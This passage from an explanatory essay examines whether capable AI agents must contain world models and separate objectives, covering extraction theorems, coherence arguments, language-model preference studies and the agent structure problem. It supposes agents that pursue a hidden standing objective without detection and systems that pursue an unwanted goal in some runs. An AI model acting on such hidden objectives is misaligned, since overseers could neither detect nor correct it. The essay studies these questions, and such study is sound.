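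An imperfect agent's switch point may be wrong, but only slightly. With δ = 0.4, the agent could move north at k = 2, because 38 per cent is more than 0.6 times the 62 per cent chance of the other alternative. It could not do so at k = 1, where the chances are 15 and 85 per cent, so the estimate is 0.2 or 0.3. More attempts make the estimate more precise, and m attempts require a goal of depth 2m + 1, so precision increases with depth.

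For each transition, the procedure needs only about as many either-or goals as there are attempts, so the agent does not have to be good at every goal of that depth. The procedure assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free route to general agents. They also suggest that developers could extract a world model from a capable agent to check its plans for safety, and that this would work better for more capable agents.

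### Agents that need no model

The bound is undefined at depth 1 because it involves dividing by zero, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem about *myopic* agents, whose goals must all be met immediately after the first action. Such an agent only has to know which action gives it the best chance. If it moves east when told to be in cell 42 at the next step, no other move is more likely to get it there, but we can't tell from its choice whether the chance is 1 or one in a thousand.

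The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every policy is then optimal for immediate goals, whatever the transition probabilities are, so no procedure could extract even a rough model of them from a myopic agent's policy.

Neither theorem covers the second agent in the building, the network with a destination input. Its goals, such as "eventually reach cell 12", are not immediate, but their depth is only 1. The network may well have learned where each move leads, but we can't use either theorem to infer that from its success at reaching single cells.

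### Knowledge of causes

Even an agent that is optimal for goals of every depth may not know what causes what. Suppose pressing a switch turns on a light and unlocks a door in the same step. To use the switch, an agent needs to know how likely both are to happen, but not whether the light triggers the lock or the lock triggers the light. The difference matters if someone removes the bulb, because the door will then stay locked if the light triggers the lock.

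As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) shows that an agent that can adapt to a sufficiently large set of shifts in its environment must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues combine the two results to conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. "A capable agent must have a world model" therefore covers several claims, because different capabilities require different models.

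### The 20-state experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount, and used the agents' choices to estimate the transition probabilities. The table gives the mean error in these estimates.

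| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. This matters because no real agent is likely to be reliable on every goal of a given depth.

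Increasing the goal depth beyond about 100 hardly helped, probably because the agents' own knowledge was imperfect. In 10,000 steps an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03. The procedure seems to have recovered what the agents had learned, including their mistakes.

However, these agents were model-based. They estimated the transition probabilities from their training data and planned with the result, and the extraction procedure used only their choices. The experiment therefore confirms that the procedure can find an existing model, but provides no evidence that a model forms in a network whose designers did not build one in.

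### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never randomises and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin for every either-or goal succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, but nothing can be learned from its choices. Below that limit, the agent must favour the likelier alternative whenever the difference is large enough, so the switching point is again informative. The error bound is looser than for an agent that does not randomise, at about 0.18 compared with 0.10 for 25 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04.

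The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which then can't tell whether it has reached cell 41 or whether the door has opened. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually make all ten attempts at the door, so it only needs to know which alternative is more probable when it makes its first move. Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

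If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent for which every state looks the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions. Agents that must judge their success from their own sensors are closer to this case, and how much of the environment they must learn is still an open question.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Each goal gives the agent a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, as in the experiment by Richens and colleagues. For the sticky door, one success has a probability of 0.3, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.34, and four have a probability of 0.24. So the best agent chooses three failures over one success, but chooses one success over four failures. Those two choices are enough to show that the unknown probability is between 0.276 and 0.318.

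### Extracting a model from Q-values

Many model-free agents learn *Q-values*. Q(s, a, g) is the total reward an agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then continues to pursue goal g, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Accurate Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, r is the reward on arrival, and V is the value of continuing from there. Q-learning, a standard training method, adjusts the Q-values until they fit the environment. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, run this in reverse. Their method, P-learning, keeps the agent's Q-values fixed and adjusts a candidate world model until it fits them.

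One goal may not be enough, because different worlds can produce the same Q-values. In the building without inner walls, moving east from cell 41 leads to 42 and moving south leads to 51. Both cells are four moves from cell 73, so the two moves have the same Q-value for that destination, and we can't tell from it which move leads where. We can tell from the Q-values for cell 12, because 42 is three moves from it and 51 is five. The corners 0 and 9 are enough as goals for the whole building, since no two cells have the same pair of distances to those corners.

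This works because each move has only one outcome. If outcomes are random, each goal gives one equation and each possible next state adds an unknown probability, so there must generally be as many goals as states. Fewer goals are enough if each move can lead to only a few states. Letcher and colleagues prove versions of these results for several kinds of environment, and find that agents often need fewer goals than the proofs require.

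The tests in finite environments used FourRooms, a grid of four connected rooms. One goal was enough to recover the model almost perfectly when moves were predictable, four when wind sometimes pushed the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, agents trained on four goals, each a position for the fingertip. Their Q-values were only roughly right, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted model was 0.00012.

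The extracted model also covered things the agent had never been rewarded for. Letcher and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside it, for goals such as turning the joints at a given speed, and these policies were nearly optimal on the real task. Beren Millidge's point that a network need not learn facts irrelevant to its reward still stands, but few facts may be irrelevant in a connected environment. For example, an arm's current speed affects where its fingertip will be later. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error.

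The result closest to goal-independent knowledge comes from MountainCar, a task in which a car has to build up speed in a valley to climb a hill. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent to reach four positions and another to reach four velocities. The models they extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics.

The two agents had different goals but had learned nearly the same facts. They also shared nearly the same errors, which may come from the training or extraction method rather than from the agents' knowledge. MountainCar's state is only a position and a velocity, so an agent can hardly learn about one without the other. Two agents with different goals in a large environment might have much less in common. Letcher and colleagues have not tested very large environments, and their method does not apply to agents that do not learn Q-values.

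### Containing a model without planning with it

These results show that the world model is recoverable, the weakest of the four senses of separation. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem also does not show that the model sits in any particular part of the network, or that someone could edit it there.

The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 attempts for each, about 50,000 either-or goals are enough to estimate every probability. The procedure uses only the agent's first move for each goal, so a world model could be recovered from a table of 50,000 correct first moves. Yet the table would contain no map of the environment and would not help with any goal it didn't list.

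By Cifuentes's count, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, too fast for any table to cover all the goals of a given depth. A very general agent therefore has to compress its policy, but the theorem doesn't determine how. The agent might use a map with a search routine, or a network that computes Q-values. Letcher and colleagues cite environments whose transition probabilities can be described exponentially more compactly than the best Q-values. In such an environment, the need for compression would favour the map.

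Letcher and colleagues extracted the model from the Reacher agents and ran value iteration, a standard planning method, inside it to reach the new goals. They describe the result as hidden generalisation capabilities of the agents. The agents did contain the knowledge this required, but they did not do the planning themselves.

### Goals that the analysis takes as given

The experimenters also supplied the goals. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. Planning works out a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from an environment and a policy. Their own procedure works out the environment from a policy and its goals. In each case two of the three have to be known. Letcher and colleagues likewise need the reward function for every goal. Since both methods start from the agent's goals, neither can discover that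 training has produced an objective as a separate part. (Representation theorems, which derive both beliefs and a utility function from consistent choices, are more ambitious in this respect.)

A standing objective could also go undetected. Suppose the agent that detours through the canteen can pursue every goal in the theorem as well as possible, and detours only when this doesn't reduce its chance of success. Most of those goals have no deadline, so it can detour often. Its failure rate is zero, and the either-or goals reveal an accurate model of the building, including how to get to the canteen, but not that the agent has a standing objective to go there.

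## Whether consistent choices imply an internal objective

The theorems about world models take an agent's goals as given. According to an older argument, which starts from choices alone, an agent with inconsistent choices can lose things it values and get nothing in return, while an agent without such inconsistencies behaves as if it had a single goal. Since the late 2000s, people in AI safety have used this *coherence argument* to predict that highly capable systems will act like agents with fixed objectives.

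### A fee for every swap

An agent must occupy one of three rooms, A, B or C. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one coin to move to a room it prefers. It starts in A with 100 coins, and a trader offers it one swap after another.

| Swap | Room afterwards | Coins left |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | C | 99 |
| C for B | B | 98 |
| B for A | A | 97 |

The agent is back where it started with three coins fewer, and the trader can repeat the offers until the coins run out. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. It doesn't work on an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. That agent would pay at most two coins to get from C to A, and would then refuse every offer.

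No set of numbers can represent the cyclic preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when numbers can represent an agent's preferences. Their theorem is about lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities, and it has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
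- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y for the agent, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to an equal chance of Y when it would otherwise get the same Z.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other such gamble.

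An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a number for each outcome, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. We can measure the utilities by setting the best room's at 1 and the worst room's at 0. If the agent is indifferent between the middle room and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the best room and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the middle room has a utility of 0.7. The agent should then prefer the middle room to an even chance of the other two, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

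### From training to a stored objective

To get from this theorem to a separate objective inside a trained network, someone has to accept three premises:

1. Training penalises exploitable choices, so a capable system makes few of them.
2. If nobody can exploit a system's choices, they maximise the expected value of some utility function.
3. A system that makes such choices does so by means of a stored objective.

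The first premise is plausible where exploitable choices reduce reward. An agent that walks from cell 41 to 42, 52, 51 and back to 41 has wasted four moves, and training that rewards short routes will discourage this. But training only penalises the cycles that come up, so a network that never had to pay for a swap could keep its cyclic preferences about rooms. Even where training stops a pump, it may do so with a heuristic. For example, the rule "never go back to a room you have left" limits the agent's loss to two coins without ranking the rooms.

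A cautious version of the argument is only that people won't be able to predict the inconsistencies of a system much more capable than they are, because training strong enough to produce that system would have removed any inconsistencies obvious enough for people to predict. Grace similarly treats coherence as a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021).

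### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah objects that the second premise is true of every system. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his reasoning as follows. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed.

The utility function that makes this work ranks whole histories instead of outcomes. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour could come from a coherent agent, since the agent could value exactly that history above all others. Even the agent that loses its coins maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the history in which it goes round in circles and pays every time, and 0 to every other history.

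The same trick works for the table of moves from the first section. A utility function can assign 1 to every history in which each move matches the table and 0 to every other history. The table agent maximises this function, but the function only restates the table, so the goal is no more separate from the rest of the agent than before.

A utility function helps us predict an agent's behaviour only if we limit what the function can depend on. In the building without inner walls, there are 1,024 (4⁵) sequences of five moves from cell 41. If the agent wants to be in cell 73 as soon as possible, it must follow one of the ten that consist of three moves south and two moves east. But the hypothesis that it maximises some utility function over histories rules out none of the 1,024.

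Defenders of the coherence argument reply that nobody had such strange utility functions in mind. They say that training grades outcomes, so it would remove a preference for paying to go in circles. This is a good reply, and it gets stronger as developers train more systems by reinforcement learning on long tasks. However, it adds the premise that the system has preferences over outcomes. Facts about training support that premise, but the four axioms do not.

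### Agents without a complete ranking

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) disputes the second premise. He argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid *dominated* strategies. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention such strategies. Dutch book arguments do, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem does too, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

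A set of money-pump arguments therefore connects exploitation to the axioms, and Thornley thinks the one for completeness fails. He distinguishes indifference from a *preferential gap*. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either one if a dollar is added to it. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Such a person has a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

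In the pump, this person can take the egg with the dollar or go on to a second choice between the album and the egg alone. They might go on, since they don't prefer the egg with the dollar to the album, and then take the egg alone, since they don't prefer the album to that either. They would end up a dollar worse off. But their preferences don't force them to do this, and they can avoid it by never choosing anything they consider worse than an option they have already turned down. Under that policy, if they pass up the egg with the dollar, they can't take the egg alone and must take the album.

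Thornley shows that this policy protects an agent against every money pump for completeness. It also never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can predict its own later choices. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but those for the other three assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

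Many readers objected to the title of *There are no coherence theorems*. One reply in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion calls the title plainly wrong and asks for a more compelling case against completeness. Others use "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result of the form "if you avoid this kind of self-defeating behaviour, we can view you as having that kind of consistency". This dispute is largely verbal, and the second premise would not be restored even if the objectors were right about the name. A more serious worry is that gaps may be hard to observe. Once the person has passed up the egg with the dollar, they will refuse the egg alone, just as if they had preferred the album all along.

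Completeness matters less for separation than for expected utility, though. A memory slot could hold a partial ranking as easily as a full one, and a planner could use that ranking together with Thornley's policy. If Thornley is right, capable agents may have no utility function but could still have a separate objective.

### "As if" and "by means of"

The coherence argument gives the third premise the least support. The table of moves produces choices consistent with the goal of reaching cell 73, and the map agent makes the same choices using a stored 73. Both are equally hard to exploit on journeys to that cell. Many other combinations of planner and objective would fit the same choices. The theorem guarantees only that suitable utilities exist, and an observer can calculate them even if the agent never has.

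The best argument for the third premise is again compactness. An agent could store a preference for each of the 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes, but storing a value for each outcome takes only 500 numbers and also guarantees that its preferences never form a cycle. This makes it more likely that a system with consistent preferences scores options one at a time. But the score need not be an objective. For example, a program that always picks the description with more letters has transitive preferences, and its utility function is the number of letters, but it makes no plans and does nothing to bring about the things it picks.

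### Language models' choices between outcomes

The largest test of such preferences in language models comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to a ten per cent fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The experimenters generally asked each question ten times, in both orders, and used the frequencies to fit a utility with mean μ and variance σ² for each outcome. In this model, the probability of choosing x over y is

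P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The fit improved with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triads contained a cycle, compared with 25 per cent if each choice were a coin toss. The bigger models were also more decisive, and their utilities for lotteries were closer to the expected utilities of the outcomes. This held even when the models had to infer the probabilities, as with the possible winners of an election.

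*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) confirms the basic finding in newer models. Across seven models and four subjects (religions, animals, countries and policies), the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices that were not used to fit them.

Some of this consistency may come from the method. Models without a firm preference often pick the same letter whichever order the options appear in. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, because averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit much better. But the average is 50–50 whether a model is indifferent, has a preferential gap or habitually picks one letter, so the experiment can't show that a model's preferences are complete in Thornley's sense.

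Forcing a model to choose can also produce a ranking that it would otherwise decline to give. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives on a four-point scale with no midpoint and also found a hierarchy of countries. When the scale had a neutral fifth point, GPT-4o consistently valued the lives equally. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends", and they gave one of these answers to between 48.2 and 100 per cent of stated-preference questions. These results don't prove that the leanings are unreal, because a neutral option may hide a slight leaning that a forced choice reveals. But a leaning that disappears whenever the model is free not to rank is unlikely to be a standing objective.

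Consistency also depends on the kind of question. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgments, such as how much a person would pay for a flight or hotel. They found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. Because the judgments were about other people's preferences, this is stronger evidence that the models struggle to keep numbers consistent than that they lack preferences of their own.

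### Judging outcomes and pursuing them

A ranking is an objective only if it determines which plans a system carries out. Mazeika and colleagues tested something close to this with open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is well above what the letter-counting program could achieve, but naming a painting is still a stated preference. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* later tested whether the fitted preferences work as incentives, and reported a gap between utility and behaviour.

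Mazeika and colleagues also looked inside the models. They trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations as it read the description, and in larger models the probes did almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. The utilities are therefore recoverable, but a model that merely knew how desirable people find each outcome could contain the same signal without using it to choose. (The utilities of larger models resemble one another more, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping training data.)

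The researchers changed the preferences by retraining Llama-3.1-8B to match the votes of small citizen assemblies, which another model simulated using US census data. Llama's agreement with the assemblies on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The share of its open-ended answers that matched its highest-utility option fell only from 36.6 to 30 per cent, and an extra term in the loss kept its activations on ordinary text close to their old values. This is some evidence that preferences can be changed without much damage elsewhere. However, retraining adjusted weights throughout the network, so the result doesn't show whether the preferences are localised.

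A simpler intervention raises doubts about whose preferences these are. When the experimenters told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular politician, its fitted utilities changed with the name. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The weights were the same each time, so at least part of the ranking came from the prompt, which acted as a goal input. The ranking a model gives without an assigned role may be a standing objective, or it may belong to one more character, the helpful assistant that developers trained it to play.

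### Errors in long tasks

If a system had a standing objective that differed from its task, its mistakes should tend in one direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether they do by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

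The tasks included answering science questions, fixing real software and answering questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder tasks take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but succeeded about as often.

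Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less coherent, but this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* criticizes the Hot Mess paper for shifting between its technical definition of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning. The difference matters because a model can have high error-incoherence even when all its mistakes are identical. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly in 90% of runs and picks the same wrong option in the other 10%. With squared error, one of the versions Hägele and colleagues used, the total error is 0.2, of which 0.02 is bias and 0.18 is variance, so error-incoherence is 0.9. A system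 that pursued one particular unwanted goal in a tenth of its runs could get the same score.

*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies, and *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results would also fit an explanation unrelated to the models tested. Long reasoning may not cause the inconsistency. When the experimenters gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4. Perhaps models both reason for longer and answer less consistently when they are unsure of the answer.

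An experiment by Hägele and colleagues bears more directly on the difference between having an objective and pursuing it well. They trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They infer that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. But the networks only learned to predict the next step from the current position, and nobody looked inside them for a representation of the lowest point. The variance was also of a different kind. Each network always took its most probable step, so the variance came from the 4,096 different starting points and not from repeated attempts at one task.

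Error-incoherence can't distinguish the agents in the building either. If the map agent's search routine sometimes returned a random route, its errors would be mostly variance, although its memory slot would still hold 73. If the table of moves had one wrong entry, the agent using it would make the same mistake on every visit to that cell. Its error-incoherence there would be 0, although it stores no objective.

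## Whether behaviour reveals a division into planner and objective

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked the more general question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. A system behaves like an agent, roughly, if it brings about some outcome in many different circumstances. It has the architecture of an agent if it contains a world model, a goal and a search for actions that lead to the goal. Researchers now call this the *agent structure problem*, and a reference page of that name describes it as a "pre-formal conjecture", meaning that nobody has yet defined the terms precisely enough to prove or refute it.

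Behaviour alone does not reveal whether a system is divided into a planner and an objective. The three agents in the building make the same moves on the way to cell 73, but only one of them has a map, a search routine and a stored goal. Inferring the division from behaviour requires some further condition on the system, its environment or its origin.

### The lookup table

The table of moves is a small *lookup table*, a program that stores an answer for each input. For any agent that runs for a limited time, there is a lookup table that behaves in exactly the same way, which is why lookup tables are the standard counterexample. But they get very large, because if an agent's actions depend on everything it has seen so far, its table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations. With two possible observations per step, thirty steps require about 2.1 billion rows. Alex's Notes, a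 set of notes on an AI textbook, puts the table for chess at 10¹⁵⁰ entries, while the known universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Garrabrant did not think that a table directly refuted the idea, because something has to fill it in. Whoever writes down the right move for all 100 cells has to work out the routes, perhaps by running the map agent from each cell. Garrabrant therefore proposed a longer version, in which the agent-like architecture may be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought it to our attention. (The last possibility covers a program that prints every possible table, since someone still has to pick out a good one.)

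This version is easier to defend, but we can learn little from it about trained networks. Every trained network is the product of a search, gradient descent, so the longer version could be true of a network that contained only habits. It could also be true of the Sphex wasp, which repeats a fixed routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, because evolution did the searching that produced the routine.

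### What someone would have to prove

Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) describes a possible theorem that would infer a system's internal architecture from its behaviour. If a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, the theorem would show that it very probably has a world model and a search process inside it. That probability would approach 1 as, for example, models get larger. Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 for a precise statement and proof of such a theorem.

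To meet Wentworth's standard, a proof must show that the system contains a mostly isolated search process that accepts a fairly broad range of goals and returns a plan for the goal it is given. It must also show that the world model has its own interface, through which it takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. Wentworth rejects proofs that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts, such as the good regulator theorem and the usual coherence theorems, and proofs that assume an environment without hidden states. He would presumably reject the original theorem of Richens and colleagues for both reasons.

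One commenter doubts that good agents need to keep modelling and planning apart. The commenter describes an agent that starts with some plan and repeatedly samples several candidate world models. It scores each model by how well it fits the evidence, then adjusts the plan a little to suit each one, with larger adjustments for higher scores. In the long run, this agent should reach the same plan as one that first settles what to believe and then plans, but its memory never contains a model that represents its overall beliefs.

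The example is a good argument against the idea that beliefs must be in one place, but the agent still uses world models, one sample at a time. The commenter concedes that it also generally needs more computation. Perhaps the most efficient agents have to separate the two jobs, which the commenter thought would be very interesting to show.

In 2024 Alex Altair sketched what a formal statement might look like. Run every policy in a varied class of environments for t steps, and keep those that come within δ of ideal performance and whose programs are at most n bits long. Let struct(π) be a policy's degree of agent structure, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. The theorem would provide a function ε such that every remaining policy satisfies

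struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n),

with ε approaching zero as the policies run for longer and come closer to the ideal.

The limit on length is meant to exclude lookup tables. The environments have to vary because a crude rule can perform perfectly in a narrow class of them. For example, an agent that keeps to the left-hand wall always finds the exit of a maze without loops. But Altair left struct undefined, and defining it is most of the problem. He also acknowledged that some policies with no agent structure might perform perfectly in the limit.

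### How much a limit on size excludes

*Ruling out lookup tables* works out when a program is too short to be a table. Suppose a table has m entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and that the i-th distinct entry appears nᵢ times. Even with the best possible compression, *Ruling out lookup tables* (2025) shows, the table takes up at least

Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ)

bits. If all the entries are different, this is m log₂ m. A program of a million bits has room for about 63,000 such entries, so if it gives the right output for more than about 31,500 inputs, it is not a lookup table.

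By the same formula, a network with 6 billion 16-bit weights would have to answer about 1.5 billion inputs correctly to pass, even if all the inputs and outputs were different. A program that passes may still be far from an agent. For example, the short rule of directions for the building without inner walls replaces a table of 10,000 entries but uses no map or search. Selection theorems infer structure from success, and the post calls its result a very weak one.

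*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* excludes tables by letting the environment grow without limit. A finite table eventually has no entry for a new goal and takes a default action instead. From then on, it gains no more successes than an agent that always takes that action. A policy whose successes grow faster than those of every agent that always takes the same action therefore can't be a table.

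The proof also constrains the policy's internal structure, provided the policy runs on a machine that has finitely many internal states and reads its input one symbol at a time. At least two actions must each be the response to infinitely many inputs, which is possible on a finite machine only if its states form at least two distinct loops. This is an inference from behaviour to structure, but the structure is minimal. A machine that chooses its action from the last symbol alone already has both loops, and the post acknowledges that they are far from what an agent would need.

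Another reply to the counterexample is that a good enough table is not an exception. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that a table with an entry for every variation in circumstances and goals must already contain a structure that predicts the outcome of each action. But that structure may be only recoverable from the table, like the world model that someone could extract from a table of correct first moves.

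*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a stronger result about memory by looking at how often agents choose the worse of two bets. Suppose one bet succeeds with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. If an agent picks the worse bet with probability w, its success rate is lower than the best possible rate by a fraction of 0.75w. Now suppose that two equally common histories call for opposite bets but leave the agent's memory in the same state. The agent must choose the same way after both, so w averages one half and the shortfall averages 37.5 per cent. An agent with a much smaller average shortfall must have a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

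The conclusion is about what goes on inside the agent, and it holds even when the agent can't see the true state of the world. But Nayebi notes that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. This theorem shows only that the agent must make distinctions about what will happen, so an agent could satisfy it without a separate objective.

### Tea and coffee

Even if we knew that an agent had a planner and an objective, we could not identify them from its behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this for *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program observes what people do and infers their "reward", which here means a description of their preferences, not a training signal.

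These programs usually assume that people choose the best option, or choose it with some random error. Real people also make systematic mistakes, so the programs have two unknowns, the reward function R and the planner p. Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner as any function that turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes all of a person's biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

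Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. At least three pairs are compatible with that:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: takes the lowest reward | 0 | 1 | Tea |
| Indifferent: takes tea whatever the rewards are | anything | anything | Tea |

The indifferent planner is also enough to prove the general theorem. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and returns the policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

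More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. If the tea drinker would pay an extra pound for tea but not two, an anti-rational agent that likes coffee and dislikes having money would do the same. In general, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so every pair of planner and reward function has an opposite that produces the same behaviour.

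Researchers already knew of two milder kinds of ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling all the rewards changes neither the person's choices nor which outcomes they prefer. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity about rationality remains, and it allows serious mistakes. A robot that settled on the anti-rational pair would bring the tea drinker coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

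This ambiguity also remains when utility functions can depend only on outcomes, the restriction that worked against strange utility functions. The journeys to cell 73 fit a rational planner with a reward for being there as soon as possible and, equally well, an anti-rational planner with an equal penalty. Both reward functions depend only on where the agent is and when.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

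When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. Since running a compatible pair gives the policy, no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But in any reasonable programming language, some useless pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, so they come close to this minimum. One is the indifferent planner with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

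The intended pair has no such advantage. Its opposite differs from it by two minus signs, so favouring simpler pairs can't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the intended pair is more complex than the useless ones, because it has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes, and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of their preferences would have to quantify that effect for each product. This second argument is a conjecture, but even without it, simplicity would not separate the intended pair from its opposite.

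Other measures of simplicity do little better. If running time is included, the indifferent planner still counts as simple, since it takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the pairs above, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other useless pairs could divide the complexity in any proportion.

None of this refutes the argument that training favours compact policies. That argument is about which program a network ends up running, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann compare descriptions of a policy the observer already knows. Suppose the shortest program for some policy is the map agent's, with its map, search routine and stored 73. The pair with the indifferent planner then contains that entire program under the label "planner". Although the label is misleading, the program still has those parts, and an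 observer could find them.

### Unknown or undefined

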